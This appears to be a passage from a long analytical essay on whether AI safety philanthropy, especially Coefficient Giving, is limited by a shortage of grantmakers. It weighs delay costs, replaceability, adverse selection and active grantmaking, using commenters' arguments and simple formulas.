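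By then MATS also had money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave it $316,000 in June 2022, according to Bergal and colleagues. This suggests that by 2022 MATS could have found some money elsewhere, though perhaps only enough for a smaller programme. Even that is uncertain, because the Long-Term Future Fund got about 45% of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy. Berger gives no evidence that the students in 2019 had tried other funders or would have given up without a grant. Still, few people were funding this kind of work then, so it is plausible that nobody else would have paid and that the funding had a large effect. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time on AI safety and security, but it accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and some people that capable would have found another way into the field.

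Catherine Brewer, an associate program officer at Coefficient, gave 80,000 Hours a third example. Two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab used seed funding from Coefficient to launch an organisation. Brewer thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had been slower or employed fewer grantmakers, because both researchers had other offers.

The other offers make Brewer's account believable, since people with good alternatives may not wait months for a funder to decide. They also mean the researchers would otherwise have done something else, perhaps something useful. If the offers were for safety jobs, the grant's effect was the difference between the researchers' work at the new organisation and the work they would have done in those jobs. Brewer doesn't name the organisation or describe the offers, so an outsider can't estimate that difference.

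Coefficient and its staff chose all three stories from a portfolio that included 226 published AI safety grants in 2025 alone. The stories show that a single grantmaker can sometimes make nearly all the difference to whether a project exists, but not how often that happens. A better test would follow applicants whom a funder turned away for lack of time, and record how many found money elsewhere, how long that took, and how many gave up.

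### Money that waits a year

Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2026), claims in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that without another hire, the millions would usually "just sit in an account for another year."

Money in an account isn't lost. Good Ventures' founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, intend to spend down their fortune in their lifetimes, as Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* mentions. The dollars will reach somebody. What the delay costs depends on how quickly the opportunities get worse, and on what the money earns while it waits:

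**share of value lost = 1 − (1 + investment return) × (1 − yearly decline in value per dollar)**

If the money earns 5% and opportunities get 10% worse in a year, the delay reduces the value by about 5%. If opportunities get 50% worse, it reduces the value by about 48%. The favourable estimate for the leverage formula set this loss, d, at 0.4. For d to be that high, a dollar for AI safety would have to do 43% less good next year than this year.

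People who expect AI to match or exceed human researchers within a few years may find such a steep decline reasonable. Muehlhauser wrote that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected AI research and development to become fully automated within a year or two. If they are right, a study of how to supervise automated researchers is worth much more in 2026 than in 2028, and most of a fortune spent over several decades will arrive too late. Someone who expects the important decisions in the 2040s should assume a much slower decline.

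A delay can also end a project even when the money itself loses little value. As 80,000 Hours points out, the opportunity may pass, or the founder may take a job. A new organisation that starts a year late also has a year less to train people and grow. An established group with a year of reserves may be barely affected if its renewal comes six months late, but a think tank without reserves may have to lay people off.

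Delaying a grant can sometimes help. Coefficient's technical safety team concluded in early 2025 that better AI models had removed a big obstacle, the lack of useful research directions. A dollar left unspent in 2023 might therefore have bought better experiments in 2025. But few people at Coefficient seem to think the delay was lucky, and the funder described itself as playing catch-up.

The delay could also last longer than Muehlhauser's "another year". Grantmakers will have new proposals to assess next year, so a team that stays understaffed will carry its unspent money forward again. The delay ends only when the funder hires more people, speeds up its vetting or gives larger sums to groups it already knows.

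### Good proposals that nobody had time to read

Hazell says he regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, or leave them waiting too long, mostly because the team lacked staff. Ideas for active grantmaking went unexplored for the same reason. Coefficient also closed a request for proposals in AI governance, partly to free staff to create new projects.

The word "plausibly" matters because nobody had time to investigate those proposals properly, so nobody knows how many were good. But Hazell read enough of them to form an impression, and he is describing what he saw at work, which is better evidence than a forecast. Another grantmaking programme provides some support. *FAR.AI Grant Program* explains that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, could consider only researchers whom trusted experts had nominated, because of "limited evaluation capacity". Open Philanthropy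 funded those grants, presumably hoping to avoid that problem by having another organisation evaluate the applicants.

Hazell also argues that more grantmakers would bring in more money, because donors are more willing to give when someone skilled can find and vet projects for them. Coefficient's recent history is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Its partnerships team, which works with outside donors, grew from two people to ten, and the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. The new staff may have attracted the donors, or Coefficient may have hired them because donors were already asking for help. Partnerships staff also do a different job from grant investigators. If Hazell is right, the effect should be largest at an organisation that advises new donors, since Good Ventures has already decided to give its money away.

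### Scott Alexander's puzzle

Four days after Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander asked in the comments why any of this money was stuck. He said he could immediately name five organisations that could each use an extra $10 million to do good by Coefficient's own standards. He listed Palisade, Apollo and METR, which all study dangerous behaviour or capabilities in AI models, as well as MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI, but said he hadn't thought these examples through carefully.

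Alexander had a second reason for doubt. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this works, grantmaking must be fairly easy, and Coefficient could do the same. If grantmaking is too hard to do well that quickly, the fund may be doing harm and should stop. He couldn't see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient badly needed grantmakers and well-known organisations still needed money.

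Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not at the level he had in mind. So the question is why they didn't get more.

Muehlhauser answered the next day without discussing particular groups. A good organisation might still have a funding gap, he wrote, because:

1. it wants money from other funders as well, and that money is scarcer than Coefficient's;
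2. it could do some good with more money, but not enough to pass Coefficient's bar;
3. it became able to use more money only recently, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months;
4. it is in the queue for a renewal or expansion, but nobody has time to look at it soon.

Or, he added, Alexander's information might be out of date, and the organisation might have just received a huge grant.

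The claim that grantees want other funders is convincing. Coefficient had already said in October 2025, long before this exchange, that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group insists on that, a dollar from someone else can allow it to accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. Another grantmaker at Coefficient can't solve this problem by approving a bigger grant, but a different donor could, or someone who can advise one.

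The answer about the bar is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that delay does so much harm. If a dollar loses 40% of its value by waiting a year, Coefficient should prefer any grant worth more than 60% of its usual bar to holding the money for a year. It could lower the bar for METR or MATS today and raise it again once it had enough staff. If it prefers to wait, either it thinks a year's delay loses much less than 40% of the value, or it thinks these groups would make poor use of another $10 million. There may be good reasons to keep the bar where it is, such as avoiding salaries that a group can't sustain later. Even so, a reader can't assume both that the bar is right and that leaving money unspent is so harmful.

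The answers about recent growth and the queue do describe a shortage of staff, but a commenter called Buhl asked Muehlhauser why grantmakers couldn't investigate less thoroughly. An extra $5 million for a group that Coefficient examined ten months ago shouldn't need a fresh investigation. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already demanding less rigour than a year earlier. Coefficient then committed $352 million in August alone, which makes it harder to believe that most of the money would have been stuck for long. However, a few very large grants account for much of what Coefficient gives, and they are weak evidence about the smaller proposals in the queue.

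Muehlhauser said that Coefficient was also happy to fund many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees, and that in some other cases he knew things that made him pessimistic. A commenter called Larks suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which applicants fell into each group. This would take little effort and might be worth more than several weeks of a new grantmaker's time.

Muehlhauser's best answer was that he expected new staff on his team to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications. Grantmaking can include both easy tasks, such as seeing that METR deserves more money, and hard ones, such as finding someone to start a new organisation. Alexander had assumed it was either easy or hard. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruiting post from the same team at Coefficient,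 says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they'd like to support. Without a grantmaker's work on these activities, probably nothing would happen, at least for a while, though it's unclear whether enough good founders exist.

This answer preserves the case for hiring grantmakers but changes the reason for it. Active grantmaking takes much more staff time per dollar, so new hires who mostly do that should clear a backlog of money more slowly than colleagues who assess renewals. Their value would come from a few organisations that otherwise wouldn't exist. Muehlhauser told applicants they would move $30 million or more in their first year, but that figure is a poor measure of this value.

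Some donors are trying Alexander's approach. A new fund, Lightcone Commons, is using the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process with less paperwork and four rounds a year. It should give about $20 million in 2026, according to the funder bulletin, which lists Moskovitz among its first donors. So some of the fortune behind Coefficient can reach projects even before Coefficient hires anyone.

### Projects that other funders have turned down

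A grantmaker who looks for projects that nobody else will fund faces adverse selection, because others have already examined and rejected a disproportionate number of the projects that remain. Linch Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) describes anonymised cases, mostly from his work at the Long-Term Future Fund. One academic proposed a supposedly new line of research that a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang was common. Other applicants had produced nothing with an earlier grant, or faced credible allegations of plagiarism or faked data. Many of the rejected projects later got money from other funders or private donors. Some donors told one of Zhang's colleagues that they had funded a project because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would fund it, but the fund had already rejected it.

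The existence of other funders weakens the case for grantmaking in two ways. Some bad projects eventually find another funder, so refusing them doesn't always stop them. And a grantmaker who funds a project that others seem to have overlooked may be funding one they rejected because they saw its flaws.

Adverse selection is worse when other funders have already examined more of the proposals. Suppose 30 out of 100 proposals are good, and an existing funder approves 80% of the good ones it examines and 20% of the bad ones. If it examines all 100, it leaves 6 good proposals and 56 bad ones, so a newcomer who picks one of these at random has about a 10% chance of getting a good one. If it only has time to examine a random half, it leaves 18 good and 63 bad, and the chance is about 22%. These numbers are invented, but adverse selection should be milder for the same reason if funders are as short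 of staff as Hazell and Muehlhauser say. A sceptic can't easily argue both that existing funders already examine every proposal and that they leave many good projects unfunded.

A newcomer often can't tell whether a project was overlooked or rejected. Zhang says his fund rarely publishes its reasons for rejecting a project, because they may involve private information or embarrass the applicant, and other funders often don't ask for them. He also warns against assuming that every rejection was right. In one case, he held back over some minor worries about an applicant, then learned that another funder had already gone ahead without the same checks. He later concluded that none of his worries had come true.

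A commenter from Manifund, an online platform for funding projects, thought Zhang's concern deserved less weight. Startup investors accept dozens of failures to avoid missing one huge success, and the commenter argued that funders in this field should mostly do the same. If one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding all of them produces a net gain of 600. But if two of the 100 do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all produces a net loss of 1,000, and careful checks become essential. The commenter believed that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm. Another commenter replied that an investor can lose only the money they put in, while a bad grant could pay for combative, unconvincing outreach or for someone careless with dangerous information.

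This problem applies less to projects that a grantmaker helps to invent, because no other funder has had the chance to reject them. Nobody had turned down Theorem's $1 million plan, for example. But the grantmaker still has to ask why nobody is already doing the project, and the people they try to recruit may know the reason.

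## Whether someone else would have taken the job

A person is replaceable in a job to the extent that someone else would have done it about as well. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of Sophie, who takes a job at a charity and saves ten lives a week. If the charity would otherwise have hired someone slightly less efficient, who would have saved nine, Sophie's contribution is one life a week. If it would have found nobody, her contribution is all ten. If the two outcomes are equally likely, her expected contribution is 5.5 lives a week.

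In the formula for the leverage argument, u is the chance that the post would have stayed empty. Coefficient's staff say this chance is high for grantmakers, but some people doubt this.

### How the argument has changed

MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, used the example of Sophie, who is choosing between charity work and a well-paid job, to argue for taking the well-paid job and giving much of the salary away. He reasoned that the charity would find another worker, but whoever took the well-paid job in her place would probably donate very little. In this respect, a grantmaker is more like the charity worker than the donor, because the donor's money would be there whoever recommended the grants.

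Comparing Sophie only with her replacement ignores what the replacement does after losing the job to her. Todd's master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), had already criticised the simple comparison for this reason. The unsuccessful candidate takes another job, which displaces somebody else, and so on down a chain. Suppose the person Sophie beat goes to a second charity that would otherwise have hired nobody, and saves six lives a week there. Her taking the job then leads to seven more lives saved a week, six of them by the other candidate.

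In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically near zero. Benjamin Todd, its co-founder, apologised for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He wrote that the employer might fail to hire anyone else, or the next candidate might be much worse, and that a displaced candidate can do good elsewhere. He worried that the earlier advice had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including his own. He suggested asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

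Economists would put the question differently. If one more person offers to do a type of work, how many more people end up doing it? 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* explains that in an ordinary labour market the answer lies between zero and one. It depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to a change in wages, which economists call the elasticities of demand and supply:

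**extra jobs = elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)**

If the two elasticities are equal, an extra worker adds half a job. Where a regulator fixes the number of places, as with trainee barristers in the UK, an extra worker adds almost none. 80,000 Hours guesses that an extra worker at a charity adds between 0.5 and 1 jobs, because people who want to work for charities don't readily leave for other industries when pay falls. The figure may be close to 1 at a specialised employer such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, which has struggled to find people who meet its criteria.

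Some employers hire every applicant who is good enough. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, calls this threshold hiring and gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example. Someone who joins such a firm doesn't take a place from anybody. A commenter called Paul replied that something must set the threshold. He expected it to rise slowly as more people enter an industry and fall as they leave, so a new recruit still displaces a fraction of a future one.

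### 1,500 applications and unfilled posts

When Coefficient offered Jake Mendel his job in 2024, it told him that he was the only candidate still under consideration. He describes this in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, which he wrote a year later to recruit three or four more grantmakers. He was far from sure that the team would find enough good candidates, and he thought that if someone refused an offer, the team would most likely hire one fewer person.

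Mendel says the team wants people who could succeed in research, but most of them would rather do research. Those who know the field well are usually settled in other jobs, and some strong researchers who apply lack something a grantmaker needs. He also invited applicants to say if they would drop out should enough other good candidates appear, and promised to tell them if that happened. He would have had little reason to offer this if he were exaggerating the shortage.

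In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, made the same claim about Coefficient's AI teams as a whole. He wrote that they "routinely close rounds with fewer hires than we'd planned for" and had just extended a deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied.

A month after that deadline, a commenter returned to the post and shared a rejection email for the same roles. According to the email, Coefficient had received over 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction of them. The commenter concluded that the shortage was imaginary. Another commenter had already suggested that Coefficient extended the deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive, but also assumed that most applications were AI-written and came from people who knew nothing about the field.

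There may be a more ordinary explanation. The round covered biosecurity as well as AI, and many of the 1,500 may have applied in the last 11 days, after Muehlhauser's appeal. He may also have meant that Coefficient had too few promising applications. If so, "insufficient applications" was misleading, and people who spent hours on hopeless applications have a fair complaint.

A 2018 hiring round also seems to contradict the claim that good candidates are rare. In its general review of grantmaking, 80,000 Hours reports that hundreds of people applied to be research analysts at Coefficient, 12 got in-person trials and five received offers. Muehlhauser adds in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that one of the five skipped the trial, so the funder hired only four of the 12 people who did the three-month trial.

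More than a hundred of the 2018 applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the funder's mission. Muehlhauser thought the main obstacle to hiring them was that his organisation couldn't yet assess or train most of them. It usually needed about two months of the trial to see whether someone suited the work, and he suspected that several of the people it turned away could excel there later. The runner-up was therefore probably quite good, at least in that round.

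The same account supports Mendel in another way. At least three of the five people hired might well not have applied if the funder hadn't encouraged them to. So even a large pool of applicants can lack some of the people an employer most wants.

### When a fixed bar leaves posts empty

Suppose Coefficient wants to hire ten grantmakers, 1,500 people apply, and seven meet its hiring bar. All seven get offers and three posts stay empty. If one of the seven refuses, Coefficient hires six, no matter how many applicants it rejected. If 15 people meet the bar, the next person on the list replaces anyone who refuses. The number of applications shows how hard it is to get an offer, but whether someone else would take the job depends on whether more people meet the bar than there are posts.

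When there are more qualified people than posts, it matters how much better the best candidate is than the second-best. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used random simulations to see how this gap changes as more people apply. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap shrinks and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability is distributed more like income, with a few people far ahead of everyone else, the gap can grow. A bigger pool contains more good substitutes, but it is also more likely to contain someone exceptional.

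That result is about the single best candidate. In the version with a few exceptional people, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is a twentieth of the gap between the top two. So if the funder has ten posts and its best candidate refuses, it hires the eleventh instead. If the tenth refuses, almost nothing changes. Applicants don't usually know their rank, and the employer may misjudge it. When 80,000 Hours added assessment errors to the simulation, the gaps became smaller.

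### Why not hire the runner-up?

Several commenters on Muehlhauser's post asked why Coefficient wouldn't hire someone slightly worse if an empty job means that millions of dollars sit unspent for a year. He replied that Coefficient does sometimes make an offer to the runner-up, but never to anyone below its hiring bar. One of his reasons was that managers' time is scarce and valuable.

A rough calculation shows when that would be a good reason. Suppose a manager moves $50 million a year, and a weaker recruit would move $20 million but need a fifth of the manager's time. The manager then moves $10 million less, so the team gains a net $10 million. If the recruit needs half the manager's time, the manager moves $25 million less and the team loses a net $5 million. The answer depends on how much supervision the runner-up needs, which Coefficient can estimate and outsiders can't.

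One commenter thought a shortage of managers didn't justify leaving so much money unspent, and suspected that some people set the hiring bar too high because they enjoy belonging to an elite organisation. Another told Muehlhauser to hire more managers. That would help, but Julian Hazell replied in the same discussion that senior people are much harder to find than junior ones.

Muehlhauser's answer also weakens part of his own case. He wrote that generalist roles often suit people straight out of university, and named four colleagues, including Hazell, who had moved "tons of money" within 18 months of joining. (Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.) But he said the team could take only so many early-career people before it needed more managers. If managers can supervise only three recruits and five people are good enough, a junior candidate who refuses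 an offer makes room for the fourth. An experienced candidate who could manage others is much harder to replace, because without them the team may also have to turn away juniors it would like to hire.

Mendel gave a different reason for the high hiring bar. He expected his team to lower it slightly, but he thought lowering it a lot would have "diffuse long-term negative effects". He didn't explain what these were, but the concern is reasonable, because a poor grantmaker might stay for years, recommend bad projects and help choose the next recruits. He also admitted the team might be making the wrong trade-off.

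Coefficient could get more grantmaking done without lowering its hiring standards for permanent staff. Peter Slattery, a commenter on Muehlhauser's post, proposed letting more people make very small grants and giving larger budgets to those who did well. A commenter on Mendel's post sent Coefficient the names of about ten people, many of whom didn't want to leave their research but would have liked a budget to distribute alongside it. If funders widely adopt such schemes, a full-time grantmaker will become easier to replace.

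Whether the bar is sensible hardly matters to someone with an offer today. Kuhn argues that a hiring threshold should guide the decision even if it is irrational, because the employer does follow it. If a funder leaves posts empty rather than lower its bar, the people it hires are less replaceable. But Paul's objection also applies. Mendel's team was already lowering its bar a little because it had too few people, so a candidate who refuses may make it slightly easier for someone else to get in next year.

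Mendel's own case suggests how much can be lost when a post goes unfilled. The colleague who said that Coefficient's interpretability and theory grants would have been worse without him also thought he had obviously done far more for those two areas than he could have by working in them. He had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. But this colleague was helping to recruit, and was comparing Mendel with an empty post. A different recruit might have known less about interpretability but found good projects in another area the team was neglecting.

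### Are researchers easier to replace?

Research fellowships, the usual way into technical AI safety, have far more applicants than places. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Another 63 were on a waiting list, and at least one group of mentors had ranked each of them. A mentor who lost a fellow could therefore often turn to someone they already thought was worth considering.

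The person on the waiting list may be as good as the person accepted. MATS (2026) compared past fellows' applications with the ratings that mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Coding test scores predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. Only people whom MATS accepted received ratings, so the applications might predict more across the whole pool. Even so, these results give little reason to assume that the last person accepted is much better than the first person rejected.

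*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a May 2026 review of hiring in the field, reports that many research fellowships accept under 3% of applicants. It estimates that 2,000–2,500 people will complete one this year. Yet many programmes take fewer people than they have room for, so rejecting large numbers of applicants while leaving places empty, as Coefficient does, isn't unique to grantmaking. If a fellowship has empty places because too few applicants meet its standard, someone who turns down an offer may not be replaced.

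In research too, how easily someone can be replaced depends on their seniority. According to the same review, organisations struggle to find experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers, so they look for juniors who need little help. Research managers are especially hard to find. The field may therefore lose very little when a new fellow leaves for grantmaking, but a senior researcher's departure may leave several others without the supervision they need. Coefficient's technical team wants people who could succeed in research, so some of its best recruits are also the people research groups would find hardest to replace.

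Comparable figures for safety teams at AI companies are hard to find. These teams probably attract more strong candidates than universities do, partly because they pay much better. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary. A company that has decided to employ 30 safety researchers will usually fill all 30 posts, so a candidate who joins adds only the difference between their work and that of the person who would otherwise have been hired. Information security specialists may be an exception. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board needed security skills, which few of the field's training programmes teach.

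A post can be easy to fill even if the successor would work on something completely different. Transformer reports that AI safety research is concentrated in a few small clusters of ideas. One is mechanistic interpretability, which has attracted so many newcomers that some language processing researchers complain about people rediscovering existing methods. Someone who gets a result in a crowded area like this may well have only sped it up, perhaps by six months, because another researcher would have found it anyway.

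Someone with an unusual research agenda is harder to replace, since a successor would probably choose a more popular topic. Others may be ignoring the idea because it is unpromising. But a researcher with a good idea that others have missed can be as hard to replace as a grantmaker who opens up a neglected area, even if hundreds of people want the researcher's job.

### What replaceability does to the estimate

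The table shows the formula's results for the $20 million grantmaker, assuming the replacement would make the money 10% less effective. Results are in years of the grantmaker's own direct work, and cover the two extremes and a new middle case, where q is 0.4, s is 0.5, c is 0.3 and d is 0.4.

| Case | Someone else would certainly take the job | The post would certainly stay empty |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 1.4 | 5.6 |
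| Middle | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| Unfavourable | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Grantmaking still has to beat direct work's score of 0.7. In the favourable case, it does so even if someone else would certainly have taken the job. In the unfavourable case, it makes no difference whether someone else would have taken it, because a year's delay from an empty post loses 10% of the money's value, as much as a slightly worse grantmaker would lose.

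The dispute about hiring matters most in the middle case, where grantmaking does better if there is more than about a 15% chance that the post would otherwise stay empty. For a strong, experienced candidate at Coefficient, the chance is probably higher than that. A recent graduate who just meets the bar should be less confident of this and ask the question Todd suggested in 2015.

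## Whether the field is short of grantmakers or of people to fund

A philanthropic safety project needs money, people who can do the work, and usually a grantmaker to connect the two. Economists call these inputs complements because having more of one makes the others more valuable. The value of an extra grantmaker therefore depends on which input is scarce.

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend this year, and every project costs $1 million. Seventy-five capable teams are looking for money, and each grantmaker has time to investigate 10 projects. The number of projects that go ahead is the smallest of three numbers: how many the money can pay for, how many the grantmakers can investigate, and how many capable teams exist.

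| Grantmakers | Projects they can handle | Projects that go ahead | Added by the last grantmaker | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 10 | $40 million |
| 7 | 70 | 70 | 10 | $30 million |
| 8 | 80 | 75 | 5 | $25 million |
| 9 | 90 | 75 | 0 | $25 million |

The seventh grantmaker gets $10 million to ten teams that would otherwise have had no funding. The ninth adds nothing, and would do more good by leaving to start a 76th project, which the other eight have time to assess.

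Every row has money left over. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving writes that millions will sit in an account if his teams hire one fewer grantmaker. He may be right, but a shortage of teams to fund would also leave money unspent. A better sign of a grantmaker shortage is good proposals waiting for someone to read them.

Real shortages are less abrupt than this. A ninth grantmaker could improve other people's plans or look for more teams. Roles within a team can also complement each other. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that hiring a good head of operations might let an organisation take on several more researchers.

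### Plenty of money, few strong applicants

Aaron Scher, commenting on lukeprog's post in July 2026, asked when a funder would ever say it was a bad time to hire grantmakers. He described four situations:

| | Little money | Much money |
|---|---|---|
| Many strong applicants | Grantmakers are important for deciding who gets the money, but the field may not need many | Existing grantmakers can set a lowish bar and still fund good work, though extra ones could handle the volume and catch harmful projects |
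| Few strong applicants | Grantmakers should perhaps do direct work themselves, or raise money | Funders should perhaps stop hiring, and their grantmakers should move to direct work |

Scher thought AI safety today was closest to having plenty of money and few strong applicants. He wasn't sure what funders should do about it. He wrote that active grantmaking was a reasonable answer, but only if it works, and he hadn't seen evidence that made him confident it does. In his experience, most efforts to build up the field are very hard. He also suggested discounting funders' claims that they need more staff, because nearly everyone thinks they need more staff.

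Jay K, a commenter, found most of this reasonable but disagreed about the case where there are many applicants and plenty of money. Jay K argued that the legal risk and running costs of grantmaking grow roughly with the number of grants, whatever their size, and that donors attach conditions that rule some projects out. So even a field full of good small projects needs people to process them. Jay K thought AI safety might be in that situation, depending on how much one values work by people who don't expect advanced AI soon.

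The evidence from funders is mixed. Julian Hazell saw Coefficient reject or delay plausible proposals for lack of staff, which suggests there are too few grantmakers. But Muehlhauser's team then closed its request for proposals in AI governance to free staff to look for founders. It would have preferred to do both, and presumably gave up the applications because it expected the next batch to be worth less than the founders it could find.

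In its update from the second half of 2026, Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main thing limiting its impact, and later says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them." Both can be true if Coefficient needs grantmakers mainly to look for those people, in which case its shortage of grantmakers comes partly from a shortage of founders.

An earlier remark from the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, supports Scher. Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new technical safety team there, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical grants for a year or two. But when his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found. A grantmaker who was about to recruit had little reason to volunteer this, so it is fairly strong evidence about that period. It is weaker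 evidence about projects that a grantmaker could have improved or invented.

The supply of good technical projects has probably grown since then. The technical team more than tripled its grants in 2025 and judged that its impact per dollar had not fallen. Better AI models had opened up new lines of research, and training programmes were producing more researchers. However, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the search that surprised Favaloro's colleagues.

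Much of the latest growth comes from bigger grants. Of all the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has made for global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI and biosecurity, most came in 2026. A funder can spend a lot of money on a few large grants to established groups without adding many staff, so if this trend continues, the case for hiring will depend even more on active grantmaking.

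### Twenty-eight workers per grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, tried to check with arithmetic whether grantmakers are in short supply. He extrapolated an older estimate of the field's size to about 1,400 full-time workers and took a figure of 50 grantmakers from Hazell, which makes 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff (a number he got by asking Claude), there are about three organisations per grantmaker. The true figure might be lower, since many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. Abramovitch expected that a grantmaker could handle far more than three grants, especially when many are renewals.

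They do handle far more. Coefficient's technical team made over 200 grants in 2025 and had three grant investigators late that year, or about 70 grants each. Many AI safety grants go to individuals for short projects, as another commenter pointed out, so dividing the workforce by ten greatly understates the work. Grantmakers are therefore busy, but an additional one might still not find good things to fund.

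A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as cb, replying in a personal capacity, thought 1,400 was probably too low. But cb objected more to the ratio itself, because much of the job is bringing in people who don't yet work on AI safety. In cb's view, it would be better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work in the field if they had funding. Renewals can also take longer than Abramovitch assumed. One of cb's colleagues worked closely with a grantee, Heron AI Security, on a shortlist of urgent problems in information security, and Heron has started programmes to address them.

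Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He wrote that if there were one grantmaker for every direct worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should switch to direct work, so the ratio must be informative. He thought cb's alternative was less useful, since many people would count nearly all of humanity as potential recruits. He also argued that if funders have plenty of money but struggle to find projects, perhaps the grantmakers should work on projects themselves.

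A ratio of 28 to one isn't extreme enough to settle the matter, though he is right that an extreme one would. One commenter thought AI safety had rather few grantmakers compared with fields such as space technology, where specialists have to assess 75-page applications. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, had already discussed a similar ratio, 20 to one, with a reader. He said the right number depends on how mature the field is, how many promising ideas there are and how well AI systems can do direct work. He added that the number of direct workers itself depends on the number of grantmakers.

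The two sides could settle the argument with an estimate of how many people would do good safety work if someone found and paid them. Neither has a better figure than "nearly all humans", which is obviously too many.

### Does active grantmaking work?

Muehlhauser acknowledges in a footnote that founders are scarce too, but he argues that grantmakers can find more of them by spending more time looking. He says much of his team's success so far has come from people outside its immediate networks. If he is right, the ninth grantmaker in the example can create the 76th and 77th teams, and Scher's advice to stop hiring is wrong.

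The search takes a lot of staff time, though *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, from Muehlhauser's team, doesn't give a figure. Coefficient planned to hire several recruiters just to help its grantmakers find founders, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. Hazell describes active grantmaking as some of the hardest work in the job, and says it's easy to get stuck without a lot of initiative. He also says a week spent on an area nobody at the funder had properly examined could turn up exciting opportunities.

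Searches can also waste other people's time. Sophie Kim, who was developing a course for AI safety grantmakers at the time, describes how this can happen in *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (2026). A grantmaker pitches a project to someone and gets them to apply, then realises while assessing the application that the applicant isn't a good fit and has to say no.

Active grantmaking has helped several organisations. Jake Mendel's encouragement helped turn a small request into Theorem, and Smith credits Coefficient with helping Redwood Research get started. Jay K's examples include some of the research organisations that Convergent Research set up, and one case at Forethought, a research nonprofit. MATS, the success funders mention most often, is a less clear example because the students already wanted to run it.

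So active grantmaking sometimes works, but there is very little evidence about how often. *Help us find founders* says the team has done it multiple times "to (I think) great success", and Muehlhauser's later post claims "strong success". Neither says how many founders the team approached, how many agreed, or how their organisations have done since. Hazell says many of the most impressive wins he knows of are too sensitive to describe, and suggests that people considering the career ask grantmakers about them privately. A candidate with an offer should do that, and ask about the failures too.

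Little more is known about how new organisations perform in general. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that the number of AI safety organisations founded each year is in the low tens, and that perhaps just a few have much impact. If most new organisations achieve little, a grantmaker who launches one a year may work for several years without a success, though one on the scale of MATS could justify all of that work.

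### Founding an organisation yourself

A person who can spot a gap and design a project to fill it could also run the project. Buhl, a commenter who has done some work for an incubator that helps people start organisations, suggests as a rule of thumb that founding one thing yourself usually does more good than getting others to found a couple. It is hard to pass on a vision, and hard to find anyone talented enough who isn't already doing something equally good.

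The rule leaves out how long each job takes. Suppose you would spend four years building one organisation, and call its value 1. As a grantmaker, you might get four organisations started in that time. If each is worth half as much as yours because its founder only half shares your vision, they are worth 2 in total. But if those founders give up other useful work worth 60% of what they now achieve, the gain falls to 0.8, which is less than you would have achieved by founding your own. If they give up only 20%, the gain is 1.6 and grantmaking does more. These numbers are invented, but the better choice in this example depends on what the founders would otherwise have done, so Buhl's second reason, about what talented people are already doing, may matter as much as the first.

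Hazell thinks founding is probably the more neglected of the two careers, but says the choice might be a close call for someone who could either start an organisation or join a funder like Coefficient at a senior level. He notes that some founders would make poor grantmakers. The reverse must also be true, since someone who is good at judging plans may be bad at hiring or hate fundraising.

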